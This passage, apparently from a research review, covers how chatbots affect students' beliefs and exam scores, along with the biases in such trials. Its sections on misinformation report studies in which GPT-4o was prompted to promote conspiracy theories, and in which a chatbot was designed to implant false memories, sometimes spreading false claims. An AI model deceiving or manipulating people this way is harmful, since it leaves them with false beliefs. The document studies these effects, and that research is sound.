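| False beliefs | 20 | 12 | 27 |
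| No belief | 40 | 22 | 23 |

An ordinary exam on the town's history would show her gain of ten marks but not her seven extra false beliefs. Her marks and her false beliefs can both increase because she started with no belief about 40 of the questions, and the chatbot filled many of those gaps, sometimes wrongly.

Her true beliefs increase as long as the answers she takes in are true more often than her own beliefs were. She retained 43 answers about the town, and 27 of them (63%) were true, compared with 40% of her original beliefs. If she remembers true and false answers equally well, better retention makes the changes larger but does not reverse them. To find the effect of the chatbot, researchers would also have to subtract what she would have learned from a textbook or a web search.

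### How often chatbots are wrong

Chatbots' error rates depend heavily on the question. GPT-4 got about half of the Turkish maths problems wrong in 2023. By contrast, No More Marking, a company that runs school assessments, describes a later study in which an AI tutor made errors in only 0.14% of its messages. Models still make mistakes on harder questions. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a test of how well models judge their own accuracy, the most accurate of fifteen models answered 82.7% of questions correctly. Nearly all the models did well on the mathematics questions, but the test also includes questions categorised as "unknowable", and a human tester scored only 70.5% overall. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested.

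The French Revolution column therefore probably describes the core of a school syllabus better than the town column does. Obscure topics are riskier, and a student has little way of knowing when she has moved on to one.

### How often learners accept a wrong answer

Researchers can measure how often learners accept a chatbot's errors by planting some. For *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?* (2025), Li, Song and colleagues built a chatbot that taught introductory statistics and gave particular wrong answers. The 177 learners, who included college students and older adults, also had an online textbook and a search engine, and could earn a small bonus by reporting errors. Stevens Institute of Technology's *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025) reports that learners had only about a 15% chance of successfully reporting an error. Those who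 encountered the errors got 25% to 30% of the practice problems right, compared with 60% to 66% for those whose chatbot made none.

Some learners may have noticed an error without reporting it, but the gap in practice scores suggests that many believed what they read. The study was quasi-experimental, so the groups may have differed in other ways too. It also measured what learners did during the lesson, not what they believed weeks later. Learners who knew less about statistics lost more accuracy when they met errors. In the model, such students have few true beliefs to lose, but they can form false beliefs about the many things they haven't yet learned.

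*When LLMs Hallucinate*, by Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues, reports a trial with 252 maths learners. Those whose feedback was always wrong still improved more than those who had no feedback. They also spent longer on the problems and were more confused, so the researchers suggest that these learners noticed the mistakes and thought harder. Learners whose feedback was wrong half the time showed no clear gain. Students soon notice feedback that is wrong every time, but an ordinary chatbot is usually right, so they have little reason to check its occasional wrong answers.

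The best estimates of how often people accept a chatbot's answers come from reasoning puzzles. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave people seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer, and an optional chatbot that was secretly set to be wrong about half the time. People who consulted it followed 93% of its correct answers and 80% of its wrong ones. Since the chatbot's wrong answer was always the tempting one, some of them would have given it without the chatbot. A wrong date isn't tempting in this way, but a beginner has no reason to doubt it.

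Rejecting correct answers also lowers accuracy. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), people who had consulted a model were right 71% of the time, while the model alone was right 75% of the time, so on average they would have done better to accept all of its answers.

This makes warnings hard to get right. In a follow-up, *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) found that learners adopted fewer wrong answers from a chatbot that always expressed uncertainty, but the effects on learning were mixed. The model may explain why. If constant warnings cut both of the invented student's acceptance rates by 30 percentage points, her true beliefs about the French Revolution fall from 66 to 57, and her false beliefs rise slightly because she also rejects corrections. Showing warnings only on doubtful answers would avoid this, but the chatbot would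 have to identify those answers.

### Chatbots against web search

Students without a chatbot would often search the web, which also contains plenty of errors. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) compared chatbots with web search in a trial of 1,147 UK residents, run mainly by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Participants rated how far they agreed with true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19. They then researched two of the four topics, using either a chatbot or a search engine, and rated the statements again.

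Research with either chatbots or search strengthened belief in the true statements and weakened belief in the false ones. The estimated effect of doing research was 0.26, and the estimated difference between chatbots and search was 0.02, with a range from −0.09 to 0.13. Chatbot users took 18 minutes on average, and search users took 20.

These numbers do not show that the two tools are equally effective, although Luettgau and colleagues present them that way. They decided in advance that a difference of up to 0.05 either way would be negligible. To show equivalence, the whole range should lie within those limits, but it extends well beyond them on both sides. Relative to the effect of doing research, chatbots might have been a third less effective than search or one and a half times as effective. The trial found no sign that chatbots misinform people more than search does, but it could have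 missed a moderate difference.

In *AI chatbots and political learning*, Taylor and Richey found a similar result in two nationally representative US experiments, one on crime rates and one on vaccine safety. People who used ChatGPT learned more than people with no outside help, and about as much as people who used Google.

A chatbot could be more dangerous than a search engine if it agreed with a student's existing mistakes. The model above omits this possibility because it assumes the chatbot's errors are unrelated to the student's. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024), people who had watched a video of a robbery were interviewed by a chatbot designed to confirm false details, such as that the robbers had arrived by car. It produced more false memories than a scripted chatbot did. But in a second study with 1,711 people, Luettgau and colleagues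 told GPT-4o to support whatever users already believed, and beliefs changed no differently than with the standard version. Perhaps political views held for years are harder to change with a few minutes of agreement than the memory of a video seen once.

### Correcting beliefs that people hold firmly

Chatbots can also correct false beliefs that people are reluctant to give up. In experiments published in 2024, Costello, Pennycook and Rand had people describe a conspiracy theory they believed and then discuss it with a chatbot that argued against it. Their belief in it fell sharply and had not risen much two months later. Two months is the longest follow-up in the research on chatbots and belief accuracy described here.

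Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, repeated the experiment with 2,193 US adults to find out what causes the change. Average belief in the theory fell from 80.5 to 65.9 on a 100-point scale among people who discussed it with GPT-5.2, compared with a fall of 1.4 points among those who discussed an unrelated topic. Of those who initially thought the theory more likely true than false, 23% ended up thinking it more likely false.

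The facts seem to account for most of the effect. In a separate experiment with GPT-4, the standard conversation lowered belief by 10.9 points, but a chatbot that had to persuade without evidence or reasoning lowered it by only 3.8. Telling people that the chatbot would try to change their minds made no clear difference, and a single tailored message had about 79% of the effect of a full conversation. Boissin and colleagues had found in 2025 that the conversations worked about as well when people thought they were talking to a human expert. The 2026 experiments measured belief only immediately afterwards, so the evidence that the change lasts still comes from 2024.

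The fall in conspiracy belief was still present after two months, which looks better than the results for facts in earlier sections, where some gains halved within a week. But the tasks differ, because a student has to remember the facts themselves, while someone who has abandoned a conspiracy theory only has to remember that she no longer believes it, even if she has forgotten every argument.

### When the chatbot argues for something false

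The same method can make beliefs less accurate. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and randomly assigned them a chatbot that argued for or against it. A separate AI system then checked the chatbot's claims.

| Chatbot | Arguing for: false claims | Arguing for: change in belief | Arguing against: false claims | Arguing against: change in belief |
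|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | 26.5% | +13.6 | 11.8% | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | 22.8% | +11.9 | 4.5% | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate arguments | 5.9% | +4.6 | 4.0% | −11.0 |

In the first two experiments, people moved about as far towards the theory as away from it, and they rated the arguments for it as stronger. A later conversation that corrected the false claims left belief lower than at the start. Another model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote the theories.

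The bottom row of the table matters most for schools. A student's chatbot is seldom instructed to lie, but the student may well ask it for the best case for one side of an essay. Even when instructed to be accurate, GPT-4o raised people's belief in the theories by 4.6 points. Some of its claims were still false, but a chatbot can also mislead by choosing only true facts that support one side, and a count of false claims would not detect that.

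Developers could also make chatbots less accurate by making them more convincing. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people and checked more than 466,000 of the models' claims. Extra training for persuasion raised persuasiveness by up to 51%, and prompting by up to 27%. Where these methods made a model more persuasive, they also made its claims less accurate. In the belief model, this lowers c while making students more willing to accept what they read.

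### Judging new claims without the chatbot

Correcting one false belief does not teach people to spot others. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025), 67 adults judged whether news items were real or fake in three sessions over four weeks. Their accuracy rose by 21 percentage points while they could talk to a chatbot. When they judged new items without the chatbot immediately afterwards, their accuracy was 15 points lower in the last session than in the first. The study had no group without a chatbot, so boredom or tiredness could explain this fall. Accuracy at the start of each session, before anyone had used the chatbot, also fell over the four weeks, but by a smaller amount that could be due to chance.

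A larger trial, *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (Jaidka, Mujtahid and colleagues, 2026), did have a control group. It showed about 2,200 people in the United States, India and Singapore genuine photographs with false captions. One group used a chatbot that took them through the checks step by step, asking questions before it gave a verdict. They became slightly better at telling true claims from false ones (by about 0.1 SD), but a week later the advantage had gone and they had slipped relative to the control group. This resembles the results for AI tutors, where questions and hints alone did not guarantee lasting gains.

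### Do chatbot users overrate what they know?

A false belief does less harm if the student suspects it may be wrong. Calibration is how closely a student's confidence matches her accuracy. When a well-calibrated student says she is 70% sure, she is right about 70% of the time. Researchers often score confidence with the Brier score. For each answer, they take the student's stated confidence, from 0 to 1, subtract 1 if the answer was right or 0 if it was wrong, and square the result. The score is the average of these squares, and lower is better.

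Suppose three students answer the same five questions, and each gets the same three right.

| Student | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong | Average confidence minus share correct | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 90% | 90% | +30 points | 0.33 |
| Ben | 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.24 |
| Cara | 90% | 20% | +2 points | 0.02 |

Each of Ana's right answers adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and each wrong one adds 0.9² = 0.81, for a total of 1.65, or 0.33 per question. Ben is not overconfident, but he cannot tell which of his answers are wrong. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (2025) calls the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones sensitivity and treats it separately from calibration. Cara has this ability, so she knows which two answers to look up. All three students would score 60% on an ordinary exam.

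Chatbots raise people's confidence, but greater accuracy can justify part of the rise. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people with the chatbot averaged 77% confidence, and people without it averaged 65%. Those with the chatbot were also right more often, about 51% of the time against 46%, even though the chatbot was wrong on half the puzzles. Overconfidence, the gap between confidence and accuracy, therefore grew from about 20 points to 26, an increase roughly half as large as the rise in confidence.

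Other results are mixed. Taylor and Richey found that ChatGPT users were about as confident as Google users. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), people were overconfident with or without a chatbot, but those with one were better calibrated. Jaidka and colleagues cite a trial of 894 people in which those who got political information from a chatbot felt they had learned more than those who read it as a list, but were worse at recognising misinformation.

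Most of these studies measured confidence while people had the chatbot or just after they had used it. For students, confidence in what they know on their own weeks later matters more. The Turkish students who practised with an ordinary chatbot seemed unaware that they had learned less, which gives some reason for concern. Other trials could easily check for this by asking students after a delayed test to estimate how many questions they had answered correctly, as Contractor and Reyes did.

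### Most of the participants were adults

Nearly all the people in the political, conspiracy and misinformation studies were adults, and most took part online in a single sitting. Few of the studies tested beliefs again later, and none of those described here followed people beyond two months. We cannot tell from these studies whether a 14-year-old who uses a chatbot for several years will end up with more true beliefs, more false ones or both.

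Younger students might accept more errors because they know less, as the beginners in statistics seem to have done. Researchers have started to plant errors in chatbots for children. In *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (2026), children set up their own chatbots, and a hidden system made some replies wrong, but only when a child had written poor instructions. The children who saw the most errors were therefore also those who had set up their chatbots least well. A trial that planted errors at random would measure more clearly how many of the errors children believe.

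School may also correct a chatbot's errors about subjects it teaches, while errors about other things, such as the student's town, are likely to go uncorrected. If a chatbot misdates the French Revolution, for example, the student will probably hear the right date from her teacher or lose a mark and find out why.

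## Why do the trials disagree, and what can bias them?

Strong trials make up a small share of the research on AI in education. In their March 2026 review, Fesler and colleagues searched a Stanford repository of more than 800 papers and found 20 with strong causal evidence. By the end of June the repository held 1,686 papers, and in November Walker and colleagues counted 52 with strong evidence. For this update they searched 868 papers, of which 201 described a randomised trial or a comparable design, but only 32 passed the checks for relevance and rigour. A language model did the first screening, so it may have discarded a few good trials.

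The 52 papers provide little evidence about schoolchildren. Ten study only tools for teachers, and most of the newer papers cover studies in universities. Five of the new studies of student tools come from US schools, up from none in March.

### What the November review concludes

Walker and colleagues conclude that AI is more likely to help students learn when they use it to understand material than when they have it produce work for them, though neither use helps consistently. This supports the March finding that students do better while they have AI but show mixed results without it. Students tend to enjoy working with AI even in trials where they learn no more from it.

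Two newer trials of ordinary chatbots found gains on unaided tests among US undergraduates, whereas the evidence available in March had pointed towards harm. One was the Middlebury trial. In the other, 179 students, most of them in engineering, spent three days studying machine learning with ChatGPT or with other resources. The March evidence included the Turkish maths trial and an essay-writing experiment in which 83% of chatbot users could not quote from their own essays, compared with 11% of the other participants.

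The case for withholding answers is also weaker than it was in March. In a trial of 199 US college students by Cao and colleagues, those who immediately received the correct answer and an explanation later scored higher than those who first got encouragement and hints. An answer may do less harm once a student has tried the problem, which could explain the apparent conflict with the Turkish result. Cao's students were getting feedback on work they had submitted, while many of the Turkish students asked for the answer at the start. However, a trial of 97 graduate students found no clear benefit on a later test from requiring them to attempt a task before using AI.

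The November review also covers questions that the earlier one did not, such as when a tutor should step in and how AI affects motivation and trust. The trials on timing have conflicting results.

### Different questions and small samples

Some trials disagree only because they measure different effects. Contractor and Reyes point out that many test a customised tutor instead of an ordinary chatbot, and that some compare AI with a strong alternative, such as taking notes, rather than with what students would normally do. The trials also differ in whether students could choose how long to study.

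Chance explains some of the remaining disagreement. Three of the trials in the November review had 20 to 24 participants. With 24 students in two equal groups, the margin of error is about 0.8 SD, so two trials of the same chatbot could easily find opposite effects. Larger trials reduce this problem but not bias, which is error that remains however many students take part.

### When students ignore their assignment

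Contamination occurs when students in the control group use a chatbot anyway. It usually shrinks the measured effect, whether the chatbot helps or harms:

measured effect = effect of using a chatbot × (share of chatbot group using one − share of control group using one)

Suppose students who revise for a history exam without a chatbot average 60 points, and revising with one lowers scores by 6 points. If 90% of the chatbot group use it, the group averages 54.6 points.

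| Control students using a chatbot | Control group's average | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60.0 | −5.4 |
| 30% | 58.2 | −3.6 |
| 60% | 56.4 | −1.8 |
| 90% | 54.6 | 0 |

Researchers who know how many students in each group used a chatbot can correct for the shrinkage by dividing the measured effect by the difference in usage rates. If 90% of the chatbot group and 60% of the control group used one, the corrected effect is −1.8 ÷ (0.9 − 0.6) = −6 points. But the margin of error grows in the same proportion. A margin of 2 points becomes nearly 7, so the researchers couldn't tell a loss of 6 points from no effect.

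Contamination can also create an apparent effect where there is none. Suppose students average 60 whether they study with a new AI tutor or a textbook. If half the control group revises with an ordinary chatbot and scores 6 points lower on average as a result, the control group averages 57, and the tutor appears to raise scores by 3 points.

Supervision is the best way to keep the control group from using AI. More than 80% of Middlebury students already used AI, but with proctors in the room, only about 1% of Contractor and Reyes' control group said they had used it. Researchers cannot supervise homework this closely, so they should at least ask both groups what they used.

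The opposite problem arises when students in the chatbot group never open the chatbot, because the intention-to-treat effect then understates the effect of using it. At Middlebury, the intention-to-treat gain on the immediate test was 0.28 SD, but Contractor and Reyes estimate 0.41 SD for students who used AI because they were allowed to. The larger estimate applies only to these students, and those who ignored the chatbot might have gained less from it.

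### Extra lessons and novelty

Extra teaching time biases the estimate upwards if only the chatbot group receives it, as may have happened in the Nigerian after-school programme. A trial with 1,423 pupils in Sierra Leone largely avoided this problem because teachers used a chatbot, Google's Gemini, within ordinary maths lessons. They used it in half their lessons for eight weeks, which raised scores by 0.26 SD compared with standard teaching. Those lessons also included pair work and class discussions, which might have helped without Gemini. A fairer control group would have had the same activities as well as the same hours.

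Novelty usually biases short trials upwards too, because students may pay more attention to a tool while it is new. In an online economics course in Türkiye with 28,833 students, personalised AI messages modestly raised midterm scores but had no significant effect on final exam scores. A novelty effect that wore off would produce this pattern. Short trials can also underestimate a tool's effect, because beginners may use it badly. Researchers can reduce both biases by letting students practise with the tool before the trial starts, and can then check whether the effect changes from week to week.

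### Who takes the final test

The Turkish messages may instead have failed to raise final exam scores because they increased the number of students who sat the exam. Suppose 80 of 100 students would normally take it and average 70 points. If the messages bring in five weaker students who average 40, the overall average falls to about 68, even though nobody has learned less.

Dropout before a delayed test can cause the same kind of bias, even when both groups lose similar numbers of students, as in Barcaui's trial. The chatbot group's average rises if its weak students leave and falls if its strong students do. Researchers can reduce dropout by paying students to return or by holding the test in a lesson they would attend anyway. They can also recalculate the result as if the missing students had done very well or very badly, and if this changes the conclusion, the trial cannot support it.

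A trial can also have many students but few classes or instructors. The clearest example is the Maryland trial, which had 2,379 students but only 30 instructors. Having so few can cause error in either direction, and ignoring that error makes a chance result look more certain than it is.

Even the Middlebury trial has a mild form of the problem. Contractor and Reyes randomly assigned students to 16 lab sessions, then chose by lottery which sessions could use AI, so a noisy room would have affected about 13 students at once. Their margins of error do not account for this, although the gain remains when they leave out any one time slot. Researchers usually address the problem by including more classes and calculating the margin of error from differences between classes. Assigning students individually within each class would also help, but classmates could then share the chatbot, which would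 increase contamination.

### Tests, companies and old models

A test that closely matches the lesson shows larger gains and losses than a broader test would. Contractor and Reyes call their 0.28 SD gain large because the median effect in 747 education trials with standardised tests was 0.10 SD. But their test covered one topic that students had just studied, so part of the difference comes from the test. Results can also differ between standardised tests. In one US study without random assignment, pupils who used an AI reading and writing programme scored higher than other pupils on a state exam but no higher on another standardised test. Researchers should therefore name their main test before the trial starts, and preferably include a test that was not designed around the lesson.

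Companies often help test their own products, as Google did in Sierra Leone and OpenAI did with study mode. This probably biases published results upwards, because a company can pick a weak comparison or leave a disappointing trial unpublished. A company's involvement does not make a particular result wrong, however. Independent researchers can reduce the risk of bias if they control the data, register their analysis in advance and have the right to publish whatever they find.

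A tool may also have changed by the time its evaluation is published, as Stanford SCALE's *Artificial Intelligence in K–12 Schools* warns. The English trial that compared a chatbot with note-taking, for example, came out in 2026 but used GPT-3.5 Turbo. It is hard to know which way this biases the evidence. Newer models explain better and make fewer mistakes, but they also write better essays, so students may be more tempted to let them do the work. Repeating a short trial with each new model would show whether the effect is changing.

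### What pooling the trials can add

A meta-analysis averages many studies, which reduces the influence of chance and can reveal patterns that no single trial could, but it cannot remove a bias that the studies share. For example, if all of them test students within a week, pooling them will not show what students remember a year later.

*LLAMA LIMA* (Strohmaier, Bödefeld and colleagues, 2026) is a "living" meta-analysis of generative AI in maths, updated every two months. The November version covers 37 studies with 6,061 learners and estimates an average gain of 0.52 SD.

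That figure depends heavily on small studies. The three largest studies include half of all learners and found effects of only 0.03, 0.15 and 0.34 SD, while all 12 studies with effects above 1 SD had fewer than 200 learners. Counting every learner equally would give an average of about 0.32 SD. Small studies may find larger effects because researchers can run an intensive programme well with 30 children, or because small studies with unremarkable results tend to go unpublished. Strohmaier and colleagues checked for this publication bias and found weak evidence against it.

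The average also combines results that differ in important ways. The Turkish trial contributes 24 effects, which pool to 0.03 SD across GPT Base and GPT Tutor, although only GPT Base clearly lowered exam scores. Strohmaier and colleagues compared studies on 13 characteristics, such as learners' age and the timing of the test, and found larger effects where AI supplemented regular teaching than where it replaced the teacher. But they did not compare studies by whether students had AI during the test, so the 0.52 SD cannot be read as a gain in unaided knowledge.

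*A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) separates results for programming courses by whether students could use AI in the exam. Students taught with AI did much better when they could use it in the exam, but the average effect was close to zero when they could not. Contractor and Reyes also pooled 14 other randomised studies in various subjects, all of which tested students without AI.

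| Meta-analysis | Studies | Average effect (SD) | Range of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strohmaier and colleagues, maths | 37 | 0.52 | 0.32 to 0.72 |
| Maier and colleagues, AI allowed in the exam | 3 | 0.76 | 0.24 to 1.28 |
| Maier and colleagues, AI barred from the exam | 7 | −0.06 | −0.36 to 0.24 |
| Contractor and Reyes, unaided tests | 14 | 0.19 | 0.08 to 0.29 |

The 0.19 SD estimate is the most useful of these for judging what students learn, because it comes only from randomised trials with tests taken without AI. Six of the ten studies of learning that Maier and colleagues pooled were not fully experimental, and many did not check whether students had used the AI they were given. Their estimate for exams without AI is also so uncertain that it is consistent with a gain of 0.19 SD. But that gain is an average over ordinary chatbots and specially built tutors, so it cannot be used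 to predict the effect of either in a particular school.

Meta-analyses can also be wrong. In May 2025, Jin Wang and Wenxiang Fan published "The effect of ChatGPT on students' learning performance, learning perception, and higher-order thinking", which pooled 51 studies and reported moderate to large benefits. Six days later, Bartoš and colleagues posted a reanalysis that found substantial publication bias. The original paper became one of the most cited on the subject, while the reanalysis received far less attention.

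*Humanities and Social Sciences Communications* retracted the paper on 22 April 2026. The National Education Policy Center quotes the retraction note as citing "concerns regarding discrepancies in the meta-analysis". The 404 Media headline *'Nature' Retracts Paper on the Benefits of ChatGPT in Education* misidentifies the journal as *Nature*, which has the same publisher.

Strohmaier and colleagues describe an audit by O'Neill that found serious problems in all 14 of the peer-reviewed meta-analyses on AI in education it examined. A living meta-analysis is at least easier to correct. For their November version, Strohmaier and colleagues removed one study because they had misclassified its control group, and another because it reported a different team's data without acknowledgement.

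### Years of free choice

A short trial could avoid all these biases and still not measure the effect of years of chatbot use. Researchers usually choose the task and often the study time. In ordinary schooling, students decide when to use a chatbot and what to ask it, and much of the effect depends on those decisions.

Contractor and Reyes describe the choice with a simple model. A student has AI write her essay when:

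reward for the AI's essay + value of the time saved ≥ reward for her own essay + value of what she would learn by writing it − cost of the extra effort

Their experiment gave students more reason to do the work themselves. Students had little else to do in the lab, so saving time mattered less to them, and they earned lottery tickets for correct test answers, which made learning more valuable. At home, a student with three assignments due the next morning has a stronger reason to delegate. Better models strengthen that reason by raising the reward for the AI's essay. The same student could therefore learn from a chatbot during a trial and outsource her homework to it the following week.

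Early choices may also affect later ones. The model covers a single essay, but it implies that students are more likely to delegate if they find writing harder. A student who delegates for a year gets less practice, so she may find the next year's essays harder and delegate more of them. A classmate who asks for explanations instead may find writing easier and delegate less. After five years they could know very different amounts, even if the difference was too small to detect after six weeks.

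A trial could measure the long-run effect of chatbot use only if it ran for years and its control group avoided chatbots throughout, both at school and at home. If 90% of each group used chatbots, the trial would find no effect, however much chatbots had changed what the students knew.

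## Did exam scores fall when students in a Chinese county took up chatbots?

No trial has kept students away from chatbots for years, but about a fifth of students in one county in central China chose not to use them. Strömberg and colleagues compared these students with the rest, using 30 months of exam records for 26,811 students in grades 7 to 12. The losses they estimate are among the largest in research on AI and learning, and the study has been influential. The World Bank cites it in its *World Development Report* for 2026, according to Straight Arrow's *Is AI helping students learn*.

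The county has more than a million people and a GDP per person of a little under $6,000 a year. The nine schools in the study teach about 90% of its secondary students. Every month, students take closed-book exams that their own teachers write and mark, in seven to nine subjects. They do their weekend homework on a digital platform that records when they open and submit each assignment. The records for each student start when she joined her current school, so they cover three years for students in grades 9 and 12 but one year for those in grades 7 and 10.

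None of these records show who used AI, so the county's education bureau asked students in a late June 2025 survey when they had first used it. The share who said they had used it had risen from almost zero in September 2022 to about 80%. It grew fastest after September 2024, when the Chinese developer DeepSeek released a new model. Students mostly used Chinese chatbots such as Doubao and DeepSeek, and decided for themselves how to use them.

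### Comparing students who started at different times

Economists call this pattern staggered adoption, because students started in different months. It allows a form of difference-in-differences with many starting points. For students who first used AI in a given month, the estimated effect in a later month is:

(their later average − their average just before they started) − (never-adopters' later average − never-adopters' average in that same earlier month)

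Suppose students who started using AI in March 2024 averaged 101 in February and 83 in September, while students who never used it went from 100 to 102. The adopters' average fell by 18 points and the other students' rose by 2, so the estimated effect after six months is −20 points. Strömberg and colleagues repeated this calculation for every starting month, grouped the results by how long students had been using AI, and averaged them.

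An older method puts all the students into one regression, which in effect uses some early adopters as a comparison group for later ones. If the early adopters' scores are still falling, the later adopters' losses look too small. The older method gave an average loss of 10% over all months of use, and the newer one gave 13%. Their estimates of the loss after six to ten months agree.

The table gives the main results. Scores are percentages of the average for students not yet using AI.

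| Outcome | 6 to 10 months after starting | Average over all months since starting |
|---|---|---|
| Homework scores | +18% | +11% |
| Time per assignment | −19 minutes (from 64) | −12 minutes |
| Monthly exam scores | −20% | −13% |

Monthly exam scores fell by about 5% among students who reported using AI for less than an hour a week and by about 30% among those who used it for five hours or more. The drop was larger in lower secondary school (24%) than in upper secondary school (17%), where teachers said students had more supervised work. Boys' scores fell slightly more than girls', mainly because boys used AI more.

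Scores fell by 24% of the overall average among the third of students who scored highest in September 2022, and by 16% among the lowest third. Part of that difference arises because both falls are measured against the overall average, so the same proportional fall produces a larger figure for a student who starts from a higher score.

### Larger losses in politics and geography

Most chatbot trials have covered maths, programming or languages. In this county, the losses were largest in the social sciences, particularly politics and geography.

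| Subject | Students who used AI for it | Fall in monthly exam scores | Fall in SD of that subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social sciences | 30–40% | 27% | About 0.9 |
| Mathematics | 66% | 22% | 0.84 |
| English | 55% | 17% | About 0.7 |
| Chinese | 30–40% | 9% | About 0.4 |

This order would make sense if chatbots mainly reduced students' knowledge of recently taught facts. A geography exam probably depends heavily on what the class has covered that term, and a student who has a chatbot do her homework misses the recall practice that would help her remember the material. Reading and writing in her own language draw on skills she has built up over many years, inside and outside school. The order is nearly the same for the entrance exams. But the data contain only total marks in each subject, so they cannot show whether students forgot facts or became worse at explaining them.

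The column for AI use makes this explanation harder to accept. At most 40% of students said they used AI for politics or geography, about half of those who had taken it up. If only that half lost anything, a 27% average loss among adopters would mean they lost more than 50%. Perhaps students used AI for these subjects more than they reported, or outsourcing their maths homework made them work less at everything. It is also possible that something other than AI was lowering their marks.

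### Why 1.4 standard deviations sounds so large

The 20% fall in monthly exam scores equals 1.4 SD of students' averages over all their subjects but, as noted earlier, only about 0.7 SD within a single subject. How far averaging shrinks the SD depends on how closely students' marks in different subjects go together. If *n* subjects have the same spread and each pair has a correlation of *r*, then:

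SD of the average = SD of one subject × √((1 + (n − 1) × r) ÷ n)

Scores in a typical subject here have an SD of about 29 points, while students' averages across subjects have an SD of about 15. With eight subjects, averaging halves the SD only if the correlation between subjects is about 0.14. That is surprisingly low, because students who do well in maths usually do well in physics too. With a correlation of 0.6, averaging would reduce the SD by only about a fifth. Varying difficulty in the teachers' exams might explain some of this, but the SD also halves in the entrance exams, where everyone in a grade sits the same provincial papers. The low correlation doesn't by itself make the 20% estimate wrong, but someone with access to the data should look into it.

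### Two sets of entrance-exam results

Students take the Zhongkao at the end of grade 9 to get into high school and the Gaokao at the end of grade 12 to get into university. Expert panels from outside the schools write the exams, and two people mark each answer without knowing whose it is. For these exams, Strömberg and colleagues report two quite different estimates that readers often confuse.

| Estimated fall in June 2025 | Grade 9 | Grade 12 |
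|---|---|---|
| Entrance exam, all adopters | 7% | 7% |
| Entrance exam, those who started at least two years earlier | 24% | 18% |
| Monthly exam, all adopters | 14% | 11% |
| Monthly exam, those who started at least two years earlier | 21% | 14% |

Scores on the high-school entrance exam fell by 7% for the average student who adopted AI, and by 24% for those who had used it for at least two years. The average score across the whole county should have fallen by less than 7%. In *The Penalty Students Pay for Using AI*, the education writer Riley (2026) mistakenly reports the 24% figure as the fall in "overall student performance."

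Strömberg and colleagues suggest that scores fell gradually because the exams also test material students learned before they took up AI. If an exam covers three years of material equally, a student who took up AI six months before has used it for only a sixth of that material. A 24% loss on that sixth would lower her total score by 4%.

By the same arithmetic, a student who started using AI two years before has used it for two-thirds of the material, so a 24% loss in her total score implies a 36% loss on that part. This is much more than long-term users lost on the monthly exams. Falling behind in one year may have made the next year's lessons harder to follow, or students may have outsourced their revision to AI as well. The estimate could also be too high.

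The evidence on the entrance exams is weaker, because a student sits each one only once. To calculate a change, Strömberg and colleagues had to subtract a score on a teacher's monthly exam from a score on a provincial exam, and they could not check whether the groups' entrance-exam scores had followed similar trends before any of them took up AI. They found that grade 12 students who later took up AI had scored almost the same on the 2022 high-school entrance exam as those who never did. In a separate comparison that adjusted for earlier scores, the average loss was 5% to 6%. That makes the 7% believable but gives less support to the figures for long-term users.

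### Did AI cause the fall?

Before students took up AI, their exam averages stayed within about 0.2% of those of students who did not. The two groups also had similar recorded family incomes, but the records list about half of families as earning less than 500 yuan (roughly $70) a month, which seems far too low for a county that produces nearly $6,000 per person a year.

Similar scores beforehand make a comparison more convincing, but they cannot rule out that something else changed when a student took up AI. The World Bank gives the example of a child whose parents move away for work. She might turn to a chatbot because nobody is at home to help, and do worse at school because her parents have gone. A student's first smartphone could also lead to both chatbot use and lower scores, since it comes with games and videos as well as chatbots.

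Strömberg and colleagues reply that such events would have to be severe and common. Only five students who didn't use AI had their average fall by more than 20% over six months. Parents were already moving away in 2022 and 2023, when hardly anyone used AI, so if such events caused large falls, those falls should have been common then too. This evidence makes it unlikely that other events explain most of the loss, though they may explain some of it.

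The accuracy of the reported start dates is a bigger worry. Teachers told students to look up when they had registered for each app, but nobody checked that they did. Strömberg and colleagues point out that if students had reported dates that were too late, their scores would have begun to fall before those dates, but no such early fall appeared. Dates that were too early would make the fall look slower without changing its eventual size.

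But it is surprising that scores did not fall before the reported start dates. Suppose one adopter in five gave a date three months too late, when her scores had already fallen by 10%. The adopters' average would then be about 2% lower just before the reported start, but it was slightly higher than the never-adopters' average. Students must have remembered their start dates very accurately, or some must have inferred them from their marks. A student who remembers that her scores collapsed in spring might assume that she took up AI then, which would produce a sudden fall at the reported date even if AI had not caused it.

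Some of the dates look wrong. Strömberg and colleagues estimate that in early 2023 the marks of students who had used AI for five months had fallen by about 25%. Those students said they had started in September or October 2022, but OpenAI did not release ChatGPT until the end of November. They may have been thinking of another kind of app, such as one that finds answers from a photograph of the question. Either way, chatbots are unlikely to have lowered their marks by a quarter by then.

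These early adopters were few, so the 20% estimate does not depend on them, but they matter more for two other findings. Strömberg and colleagues report that the loss after five months of use shrank from about 25% in early 2023 to 16% in June 2025, and suggest that students or teachers were adapting to AI. If the 25% figure is wrong, they may have adapted less than this decline implies. The 18% and 24% figures for the entrance exams also come from students who said they had started by June 2023, before Doubao existed.

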